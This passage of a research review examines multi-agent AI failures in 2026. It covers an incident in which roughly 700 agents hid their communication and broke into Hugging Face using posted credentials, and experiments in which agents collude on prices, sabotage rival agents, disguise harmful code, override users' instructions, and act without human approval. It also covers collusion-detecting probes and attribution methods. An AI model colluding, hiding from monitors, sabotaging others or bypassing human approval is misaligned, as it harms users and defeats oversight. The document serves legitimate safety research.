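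This argument's strength is that it rests on behaviour that has already occurred. But there is no agreed way to measure "halfway", and several later steps in her scenario have not happened. The agents did not try to gain lasting power, and Anderson notes that they stayed focused on passing a test. Most of the attack ended when the agents stopped running. Being able to hide from people for months would be a much larger change than an increase in numbers.

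WeLiveSecurity sees the attack mainly as a human failure. Staff had set a task without providing a necessary file, left unclear what behaviour was acceptable and failed to notice that agents had created their own way to communicate. People also had time to intervene, since more than two months passed between the first attempts in training and the break-in at Hugging Face.

The warnings that OpenAI's staff missed in May and June support this view, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. But the instructions were clearer than WeLiveSecurity suggests. According to Wijk and colleagues, each agent was told to use only one specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used another method. Poor supervision is also a better explanation for why nobody stopped the agents than for why so many of them attacked an outside company once they could.

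WeLiveSecurity and Cotra differ in emphasis, but both warn that agents working together may change one another's aims. WeLiveSecurity recommends automatic ways to stop them. Such controls would probably have been enough in July, when the agents' messages were visible and the agents openly described what they were doing in their reasoning. Cotra worries that a later group may take more care to hide from the people watching it.

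## March to November 2026: experiments on incentives, conflicting tasks and responsibility

Between March and November 2026, several teams ran controlled experiments that shared some features with the Hugging Face attack, such as a scarce resource, conflicting goals or a job divided among many agents. They varied the agents' incentives, tasks or roles and measured the outcome for the group. Most of these experiments gave agents something resembling real work, unlike the experiments on opinions and group size.

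### Incentives and authority

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built small simulations of 15 risks. They sorted the risks into four categories: agents exploiting their incentives, groups weighing evidence badly, teams failing to adapt when a plan stops working, and other risks, including hidden messages. They ran most simulations only a few times per condition, so the results are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

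In one simulation, agents A, B and C need the same processor. Each has a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of processor time cost $30 an hour, and the next 24 cost $150. Each agent starts with $180, exactly enough for its first stage at the low price, and earns $500 for completing it. The queue starts in the order A, B, C, but an agent that has just finished a stage may move one of the others to the front.

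If nobody uses this option, all three complete their first stage in 18 hours. None can then afford the second stage, because its four hours no longer fit into the cheap period and cost $600 after it. If A and C keep moving each other ahead of B, they use up the cheap hours exactly (6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20) and both finish, but B cannot afford to start.

A used the option after its first stage in four of six trials, but never used it for B. C moved A forward in four trials and B in two. In one of them, C reasoned, "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance." When the option was free, A and C tended to take all the cheap hours. When it cost $80, A completed its job but had no reason to pay for C's second turn, so C finished only one stage.

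The alliance is an interaction effect, since no agent can move itself forward. However, under the rules no agent can finish unless another moves it forward, and the alliance completes two jobs instead of none. Whether the group is misaligned depends on whether its operator wants finished jobs or equal access.

In another simulation, five agents work in sequence to reach a group decision on a medical case. The first adds risk scores, and the second recommends the treatment that clinical guidelines support. The third plays a senior doctor, and the researchers prompted it to be biased and recommend a wrong treatment. The fourth checks for allergies and dosing errors, and the fifth writes the final plan.

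The final plan was correct in all ten runs when the last two agents' prompts did not mention the doctor's standing. It was wrong in all ten when those prompts stressed the doctor's experience, even though they also included a note that authorities can be wrong. The bad advice could do harm only because other agents read it, but people had written both the bias and the wording that gave the advice weight. Ten correct runs do not prove that a group never makes an error, since a group with a true error rate of 25% would still get all ten right about 6% of the time.

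### Sellers that stop competing

Huang and colleagues also had three agents sell identical goods that cost them 10 each. Each round, the agents posted prices and could message each other, and the cheapest seller won the sale. Competition should push the price down towards 10. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over ten rounds or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when agents were also told to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they also had a patient personality. If the instructions had no effect, a difference as large as three against none would still appear about one time in six.

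*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pricing game in which agents colluded more readily. Three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit, could talk over a private channel, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

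The ability to exchange messages cannot explain why the two results differ in strength, because the sellers that Huang and colleagues tested also had it. The models and prompts may have mattered more. Anthropic does not report how often its agents colluded, so its examples do not show that such groups nearly always collude.

An explicit price agreement is an interaction effect. Matching prices through a public list also requires agents to see each other's prices, but copies of one model may each decide separately that undercutting is pointless. An investigator could test this by running one seller against a recording of other sellers' prices. If the live seller still kept its price high, even though the recorded sellers could not respond, its own disposition would explain much of the result.

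### Agents that make the same choice

Anthropic also asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

The failure looks mainly like the result of a common cause. Each agent chose a method that might do little harm if only one used it, and the system failed because many used it at once. There may also have been an interaction effect, if agents sent more requests because the others had slowed the system down. Testing a single agent on an artificially slowed system would show whether it floods the system even without competitors.

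A shared cause is even more likely in another of Anthropic's examples. When 30 agents running on the same model started a programming project together, 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic discusses this as a failure from conformity, but the agents' shared model and instructions explain it better, because agents that start at the same moment have little chance to copy each other.

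*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents running on the same model. The agents chose where to send their requests, and each group could complete up to eight jobs. The nine prompts all contained the same number in some groups and nine different numbers in others. This was a cleaner test because the researchers used the same 216 prompts in both conditions and changed only which agents they put together.

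Groups of agents running on OpenAI's Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs when they shared a number and 7.25 when their numbers differed. The agents chose option A about equally often in both conditions (160 and 158 times), but those in groups with a shared number were more likely to choose alike and interfere with each other. The loss can therefore occur without any agent persuading another. Gemini groups also did better with different numbers, while Haiku agents chose A in every condition and gained nothing from having different numbers.

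### Three agents with incompatible tasks

The agents in these groups had the same kind of goal. In an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic instead gave three agents tasks that could not all succeed. The agents were instances of the same Claude model, and each had to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. Each had four hours and started with no information that the others existed.

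With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of the system, ran programs that kept shutting down the others' work, and disguised harmful code as another agent's.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how they ended: by force, when one agent shut the rest out; by passivity, when all but one gave up; in a truce that all three accepted; or unsettled. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

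The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and negotiated. In others, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. A truce among agents is therefore not always what their users want, especially if the agents didn't consult them.

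The sabotage is an interaction effect, because an agent alone on the system would have had no rivals to sabotage. But people created the conflict by giving contradictory instructions, and the choice of model strongly affected how it ended. Anthropic could test how much depends on the agents' reactions to each other by having one agent face a simple script that keeps undoing its work. If the agent escalated just as far, the other agents' hostility would not be needed to explain the escalation.

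### Why an agent may stop waiting for approval

The agents in the language experiment seldom asked a person before escalating. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that the mere presence of another agent can make an agent act without approval, even if it would wait when alone. They call an agent corrigible if it prefers waiting for a human's decision to acting immediately or switching itself off.

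In their model, the agent is unsure how valuable its action would be. The human knows the value, *u*, but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. Waiting gives the human a chance to stop a harmful action, but the human may also block a good one. If the agent's estimate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is corrigible when

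|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent therefore waits when it is sufficiently uncertain, and acts when it is confident enough to distrust the human's choice.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that can each launch an advertising campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so each agent would wait if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the total value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂.

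In the table, the first number is the value that agent 1 expects and the second is the value that agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents are waiting, Agent 1 expects 0.39 but would expect 0.41 if it acted, so it acts. Agent 2 now expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it acts too. Agent 1 still prefers acting (−0.10) to waiting (−0.18). Both end up acting without approval, although each would have expected more if both had waited. Each agent acts because it believes the other's campaign would lose money, and the human might otherwise run only that campaign.

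The general rule depends on what an agent's action adds when the other agent acts. For agent 1 this is

z = (0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂) − *u*₂ = 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂

Its mean is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384 and its variance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The limit is therefore 0.32 ÷ 2 = 0.16. The mean is well above this limit, so agent 1 will not wait.

If the value of both actions together is *u*₁ + *u*₂, then *z* equals *u*₁ and the other agent makes no difference. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case any number of corrigible agents form a corrigible group. A small departure from this sum can change the result. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.40 from its own campaign now has a mean of 0.55, above the limit of 0.5. An agent that expects only 0.10 would still wait, so agents near the limit are the most easily affected.

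An earlier version of the paper gives the example of two nations whose agents respond to a cyber crisis. If both agents wait for their governments, each side gets a payoff of 6, and if both act without waiting, each gets 3. If only one acts, its side gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Agrawal and colleagues count such a group as incorrigible because it can settle on acting, even though it can also settle on waiting.

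These proofs are about idealised agents that choose once, at the same moment, without communicating. They show that testing each agent alone cannot guarantee that a group will accept human control, but they do not show that language models reason like these agents. Anderson lists corrigibility as one of several safety properties that a group can lack even when its members have them.

### Teams that take less care than one agent

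In the advertising example each agent distrusts the other's plan, but agents can also behave worse together when they share a goal and are not competing. Shen and colleagues compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks, ten in consulting and two in software. They based the consulting tasks on cases in which US regulators had taken action against companies. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 met business goals better than single agents but followed Anthropic's published standard less closely.

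The grader gave refusals a perfect ethics score, so Shen and colleagues checked whether single agents scored higher than teams because they refused more often. On a scale from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher with refusals included and 2.27 points higher without them, so refusals accounted for about 22% of the difference. People also rated the ethics of 74 proposals without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

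The transcripts suggest that the division of labour was partly responsible. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, often did not. Review by other agents could be superficial. In one software run, an agent proposed a news recommendation method that would spread as much misinformation as possible. The agent reviewing the proposal approved it, despite having written a more balanced method itself.

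Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the mechanism behind the misaligned behaviour and for ways to remove it. The researchers, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, reused its software tasks with five Claude models and ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

In the sepsis task, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it can't do both, so the agents have to choose between safety and cost. Of 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, and treating 27 of them to meet the 95% target brings the average cost to $1,445. The budget allows only 14 treatments, which would catch at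 most half of the cases.

The other software task is a news recommender, where articles with misinformation attract more views. For both tasks, the standard team had one project manager, which divided the work, and eight coders, which could not message each other.

| Model | Change in sepsis cases caught, team against single agent | Change in share of recommended articles free of misinformation |
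|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 point | −12 to −17 points |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer could not have predicted either gap from how the model behaved when it worked alone, or from how it behaved as a team on the other task.

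### How the researchers identified diffusion of responsibility

Psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for people's tendency to help less in an emergency when others are present. In a team of agents, it means that each agent checks or objects less because others are there. Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcript of each run and record whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, whether any had noticed that patients would come to harm, and whether any had tried to fix this. Teams running on Mythos Preview did each of these less often than single agents. When the teams did notice harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

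The researchers then estimated how much of the difference in safety these behaviours explained. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. The gap fell to 18.4 points when the researchers accounted for whether an agent had tested the program, to 16.8 when they also accounted for whether an agent had noticed harm, and to 3.9 when they added attempts to fix it. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap, and attempted fixes account for the largest part.

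This is good evidence that unsafe teams failed to check and repair their work, but weaker evidence for why. Attempts to fix the program are so close to the final result that they are bound to explain much of it. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, though it had to support each one with a quotation. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

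The coders may have been less careful because of how the manager divided the job, rather than because others were present. Each was told to build one part of the program, and Srinivasan and colleagues accept that staying within an assignment can be sensible. An investigator could check this by giving a lone coder the same narrow assignment, with finished files in place of its teammates' work. If the lone coder also failed to test the whole program, the division of the job would be the cause. If it tested more than coders in a team did, the presence of others would matter as well.

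### Why a safety lead helped more than a group chat

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the standard team. The table gives the results for the sepsis task, with a single agent for comparison.

| Change from the standard team | Additional sepsis cases caught | Part explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
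| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Coders could raise problems in the chat, but none was specifically responsible for solving them. This probably explains the difference, although the chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

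The results of other changes support this explanation. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Neither did asking coders to review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A lead, by contrast, had both a duty that no other agent shared and the power to act on it.

The document, in which the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, seems to have made coders more cautious without making them test more. Combining it with a lead was the most reliable solution. A lead alone gave uneven results with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1, and even with both, Opus 4.6 teams scored 8 points below a single agent in the recommender task. In consulting teams running on Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the ethics score above that of a single agent.

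Srinivasan and colleagues also tested single agents with two extra sentences about their responsibility for safety. The most successful teams performed within or near the range set by single agents with and without these sentences, so the improvements returned teams to ordinary single-agent behaviour but did not make them safer than single agents.

### One agent for each person

A team working for one company can appoint a lead, but agents with different users may have nobody to appoint one. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent, using five models and 77 scenarios in four settings.

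In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers needed fixes tested and merged before a deadline. The remaining settings were a fully booked clinic, where each urgent patient took the slot of someone with a routine appointment, and a group order or trip arranged by personal assistants.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
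|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code corrections, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The teams in this table could exchange messages. In the personal-assistant setting, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as these teams did.

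The comparison does not isolate the effect of interaction, because a coordinator sees every request and serves every user, while an agent in a team may know only part of the problem and has its own user to satisfy. In the clinic, the researchers tested the role of information by sometimes spreading a patient's details over several calls, which widened the gap for some models. But in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed under these conditions, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, so missing information explains only part of the failure.

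In the computing setting, larger teams left more of the work undone. The share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is consistent with diffusion of responsibility, though the larger teams also faced different scenarios. Adding a team lead improved results at every team size tested, as it had for Srinivasan and colleagues.

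A lead can supply a missing priority or duty, but it did little to help the personal assistants, because they often completed the order before reading their messages. When the researchers reran failed episodes and let only a lead complete the order, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 47.4% of them, compared with 45.5% without a lead. A rule that blocked the order until agents had read their messages raised the rate to 73.1%.

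The effect of communication also varied by task. Opus 5 teams sharing the computing budget reached 30% of the best value with messages and 7% without them. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%) in the same episodes, though they could still communicate through shared patient notes. Clearer instructions had a larger effect there. Opus 5 teams reached 95.3%, well above the coordinator, when they were told to book urgent patients the same day, use information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call.

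Teams that produced more total value did not always treat each user better. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or reduced other people's computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually produced more total value than episodes of the same scenario without it.

### Whether newer models work better together

The evidence conflicts on whether better models will solve these problems. Shen and colleagues found that replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 almost removed the ethics gap in consulting and in the sepsis task, where it shrank from 15.4 points to 0.7. Srinivasan and colleagues then found gaps of 35 points or more in the sepsis task with three newer models. They did not test Opus 4.5, and their coders worked without the mutual approval that Shen and colleagues had included. The results are therefore not strictly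 comparable, but they still rule out steady improvement from one model to the next. In the recommender task, Opus 4.5 made both single agents and teams more careful but left the gap between them unchanged.

In Anthropic's test of shared knowledge, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups running on other Claude models did so in only 17% to 36%.

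Most of this evidence concerns Claude models, and Anthropic employees took part in all the studies of teams. Results for other companies' models are mixed. Shen and colleagues found no consistent ethics gap for GPT models, partly because single GPT-4.1 agents already scored low. When Paliskara and colleagues replaced a clinic coordinator with a team and spread the facts over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 92.6% to 56.9%, while Opus 5's fell from 84.6% to 70.2%.

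## Methods developed by late 2026 for tracing a group outcome to its causes

The cause of a group outcome can mean the agents that brought it about, the mechanism that made them act as they did, or the human decisions that allowed it. For the Hugging Face attack, these might be agent 38148c posting working credentials, a method spreading from agent to agent, and OpenAI running impossible tasks with few safeguards. All three can contribute to the same outcome, and a method that finds one may miss the others.

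### Dividing an outcome among agents

Suppose that harm occurs if at least two of three agents act, and that all three do. If an investigator removes any one of them, the harm still occurs because the other two are enough to cause it. Testing the agents one at a time therefore makes each look blameless, although together they caused the harm.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game, avoids this problem. The investigator adds the agents one at a time and notes which agent's addition causes the harm, then repeats this for every possible order.

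| Order of joining | Agent whose arrival brings about the harm |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

Adding each agent triggers the harm in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. If the harm also required a password that only A had, adding A would trigger it in four orders, so A would get two thirds, while B and C would get one sixth each. In that case, removing one agent at a time would have put all the blame on A.

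In general, if *v*(*S*) is the harm when only the agents in set *S* act, the value of agent *i* in a group of *n* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of agents in it. In the original example, A makes a difference only when it joins B alone or C alone. Each case has a weight of 1/6, which again gives one third.

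The difficulty is that each set of agents needs at least one run, and probably several, because language models do not behave the same way every time. Three agents form 8 sets, counting the empty one, and 20 agents form 1,048,576. For the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, the number of sets has 211 digits.

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) applied the Shapley value to individual actions in simulated economies, financial markets and social networks. They used sampling to reduce the computation required. With four agents acting five times each, 1,000 samples usually gave almost the same result as the full calculation. They found that a small subset of the agents typically drove an extreme event such as a market crash.

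To see what would have happened without certain actions, Tang and colleagues replaced them with safe ones chosen by experts and kept all the other actions as recorded. This leaves out some of the influence between agents. If agent B wrote a harmful post only because it had read agent A's, B's post remains even when A's is replaced, and B gets a share of the blame that an investigator might want to give to A. To measure A's influence on B, the investigator would have to let B respond again after replacing A's post.

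### Scaling up to a million

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) gets rid of the reruns altogether. Its method needs a formula that calculates the group's outcome from recorded features of each agent, such as how often it posts. The calculation starts with every feature at zero and raises them all together to their recorded values. Each agent gets credit for the part of the change that comes from its own features. With one feature *z* per agent, the credit is

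φᵢ = zᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂zᵢ)(τz) dτ

Here *f* is the outcome, τ runs from 0 (all features at zero) to 1 (all features at their recorded values), and the derivative measures how strongly the outcome responds to a small change in agent *i*. The calculation took about 9 milliseconds for a million users, compared with about 15 minutes for sampled Shapley values.

The million "agents" were mostly human users of the social network Bluesky. The data covered 1,671,587 users over two weeks in April 2026, after accounts that looked like bots were removed. Tests on simulations with language-model agents used at most 1,000 agents.

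The paper tests whether a small study would give the same result as a full one by comparing all the users with panels of 100 drawn from the most visible 5%, because small studies often choose their participants in a similar way. The table shows the share of the outcome credited to the 90% of users with the fewest followers, for one technology topic and four ways of measuring the outcome.

| Measure of the outcome | All users | Panel of 100 visible users |
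|---|---|---|
| Engagement (the paper's main measure) | 76.4% | 52.0% |
| Average activity and reach | 82.7% | 4.2% |
| Variance between users | 48.1% | 0.9% |
| Inequality between users | 57.3% | 1.0% |

On the paper's main measure, the share of the top 10% doubles from 24% in the full data to 48% in the panel, but less-followed users keep a narrow majority. Calling the two verdicts opposite, as the paper does, is therefore an exaggeration for this measure, though the verdict does reverse for average activity and for inequality. A researcher who had only the panel would credit almost only prominent users, even though the full data would lead them to credit mainly ordinary ones.

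Most of the error comes from the choice of users, since about 20 of the 100 in each panel belonged to the most-followed 1%. But random panels of 100 were also inaccurate, putting the top 1%'s share on the main measure at 0.8% when it was 3.7%.

Nor can a researcher always correct the panel's result afterwards. Suppose three agents have activity levels of 1, 1 and 2, and the outcome depends on the product of each pair's levels. Each agent's credit is then proportional to its own level times the sum of the others':

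1 × 3 = 3, 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 2 = 4

The shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. If the researcher leaves out the second agent, the other two get 1 × 2 and 2 × 1, so each has a 50% share. No single correction factor turns 50% into 30% for the first agent and 40% for the third. The paper proves that such a factor always exists when the outcome is a simple average over agents, and that it may not exist otherwise.

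According to the paper, the shares are also not causes in the usual sense. On the main measure, a user's share is the average of its fractions of the total reach, the posts on the topic and the replies received, all on a logarithmic scale. A user who has many followers but never mentioned the topic therefore still gets some credit for the discussion. The method is fast because it divides up a formula, but it cannot show how other agents would have behaved if one had been absent.

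### Reading the logs of a failed task

For small teams of agents, most researchers work from logs instead. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs. The task is to identify the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how each agent used the information it received, to distinguish errors an agent introduced from errors it merely passed on. In one example, a team had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Over 1,228 failed runs, BLADE was 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more accurate at finding the decisive step than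 the same model judging the whole log at once.

Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step, because an agent may act many times in one run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports markedly lower accuracy for steps than for agents with every method it compared. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* reports that earlier methods were still less than 55% accurate at identifying agents on the Who&When benchmark.

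The definition of a decisive step also suits agents working in sequence better than many agents acting in parallel. In the example with A, B and C, no step is decisive, because the harm still occurs if only one step is corrected.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue against drawing any causal conclusions from logs. They examined a safety test in which agents encountered malicious instructions in various places. In about 85% of the tasks they could classify, the test's designers had put the instructions in responses from online services. About 85% of the successful attacks also arrived that way, so counting successful attacks alone would make these responses look especially dangerous. After adjusting for how often each location was used and for other differences, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not tell whether location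 mattered.

One method is to save an agent's complete state partway through a run, change only the history that the agent sees, and let it continue. The investigator can repair an earlier mistake, insert one, attribute the same words to a different speaker, or substitute harmless text of equal length. If the agent then behaves differently, this is evidence that the changed part of its history mattered. Two automated reviewers checked 41 papers on agent failures for studies that had restored a saved state and continued the same agent. One reviewer found only one such paper, and the other found only three.

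### Loyalty to a group or copied behaviour

Changing an agent's history can also help identify a mechanism. Earlier studies had found that agents assigned to groups with meaningless names favour their own group, which looks like a sense of group identity. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether the agents were attached to the group or only repeating behaviour they had observed.

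Chen split eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept a log of what it had given and received. The agent then made a series of one-off decisions in which it could also keep points for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the member of the agent's own group minus the points given to the outsider.

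When agents had to give all ten points away, as in the earlier studies, a group name alone typically produced about 6 points of favouritism in the 12 models that responded to it strongly. This fell to about 2 when agents could keep points. With that option, favouritism depended mainly on the ten rounds of history, which added roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models tested.

Chen next replaced the real history with scripted ones. An agent that is loyal to its group should favour it whatever the other members have done, while an agent that copies the other members should favour the other side if they have. The table shows the favouritism of five models.

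| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Groups favoured themselves, but this member was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

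Favouritism reversed in all 15 OpenAI models and in the three Claude models that Chen added later, which is strong evidence against a fixed loyalty. Simple copying only partly explains the behaviour of Opus 5.5, which copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

The experiment distinguishes copying from repaying less clearly. The scripted tests hid the group names, so agents had to recognise the two candidates individually. Terra may have been rewarding whoever had treated it well, since its scores were almost the same whether its whole group had favoured outsiders or only the candidate from its group had been stingy. But when the script showed only what the agent itself had given, leaving no generosity to repay, 13 of the 15 models still favoured their group by at least 4.5 points. After real rounds, 13 models also favoured strangers who carried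 their group's name.

Results from GPT-6 Astra show why an investigator should change the history as well as observe the group. In live groups, Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies and would have looked impartial to an observer. But every copy started out fair, so the agents had only fair behaviour to imitate. When Astra was given a history in which others had favoured their own side, it favoured its own side too.

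Playing a game for points is very different from stealing credentials, and Chen found that a plainer prompt removed the effect of history in some smaller models. The result is still a reason for caution about agents that talk of helping "the group", as some did during the Hugging Face attack, because their behaviour might change as soon as they saw their peers do something else.

### From a group's conditions to its outcome

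*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a condition that affects a whole group leads to a group outcome. The condition changes what individuals know, believe and want. These states lead to actions, which combine into an outcome as individuals react to one another. In the Hugging Face case, impossible tasks and a shared repository were conditions, the belief in a strict grader was a state, the search for information about it was an action, and the attack was the outcome.

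An explanation can be right about each individual and still wrong about the group. Zheng and colleagues imagine two players who each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first player always repeats its choice. If the second player cannot see the first player's choice, it repeats its own, and the two match half the time. If it can see that choice, it may copy it, so that they always match, or do the opposite, so that they never match. In every case each player chooses 1 half the time, so an investigator who looked only at individual rates could not tell whether contact produced agreement or prevented it.

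The paper tests how well language models simulate people and does not study misconduct by agents. Models first predicted the direction of each effect in 30 classic social experiments, and agents then acted the experiments out. Each model's score was the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the opposite direction. The best model scored 0.847 for predictions (92.0% minus 7.3%) but only 0.453 for simulations (66.0% minus 20.7%). Results tended to be worse for experiments with more steps between condition and outcome, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways. The simulation score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 depending on the wording of one shared instruction.

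This matters when investigators cannot rerun the original agents, as with the research model that OpenAI deactivated. They could ask another model what the agents would have done, or have it imitate them in a rerun. The study's results suggest that neither substitute would be reliable, although it did not test models that imitate other models.

### Looking inside the models

All the methods so far rely on what agents write and do. In *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) argue that such evidence can document a failure but not explain it, and that researchers should also study the computations inside each model.

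Lee and colleagues imagine two agents discussing whether to exclude a group of people from a forum, and drifting towards saying yes. A researcher finds that, in one agent, an attention head (a component through which a model draws on earlier text) is copying the other agent's harmful words. The researcher weakens this copying and reruns the conversation. If the agents no longer agree on the exclusion, the copying was part of the cause. Lee and colleagues suggest recording such findings on "mechanism cards", which would list the components involved, the evidence and predictions that others could test.

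Their paper is a research agenda and contains no experiments. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) describes something closer to a practical tool. The researchers recorded the internal activity of four openly available models as agents wrote public messages, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones. As a check, they trained another probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it did little better than chance.

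A probe can flag possible collusion even when messages look innocent, but it cannot show why the agents began to collude. It also needs examples already labelled as collusion and access to the model's internal numbers, which outside investigators rarely have for commercial models. Lee and colleagues add that this analysis takes a lot of computation for large groups.

### The records an investigator needs

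To find out whether a human decision contributed, an investigator can rerun the agents with only that decision changed, much as OpenAI did with its safeguards. Outsiders usually cannot do this because they lack the records.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and personality files, with dates | Whether a person asked for the behaviour |
| Memory files and every change to them | Whether an agent acted on something it had read earlier |
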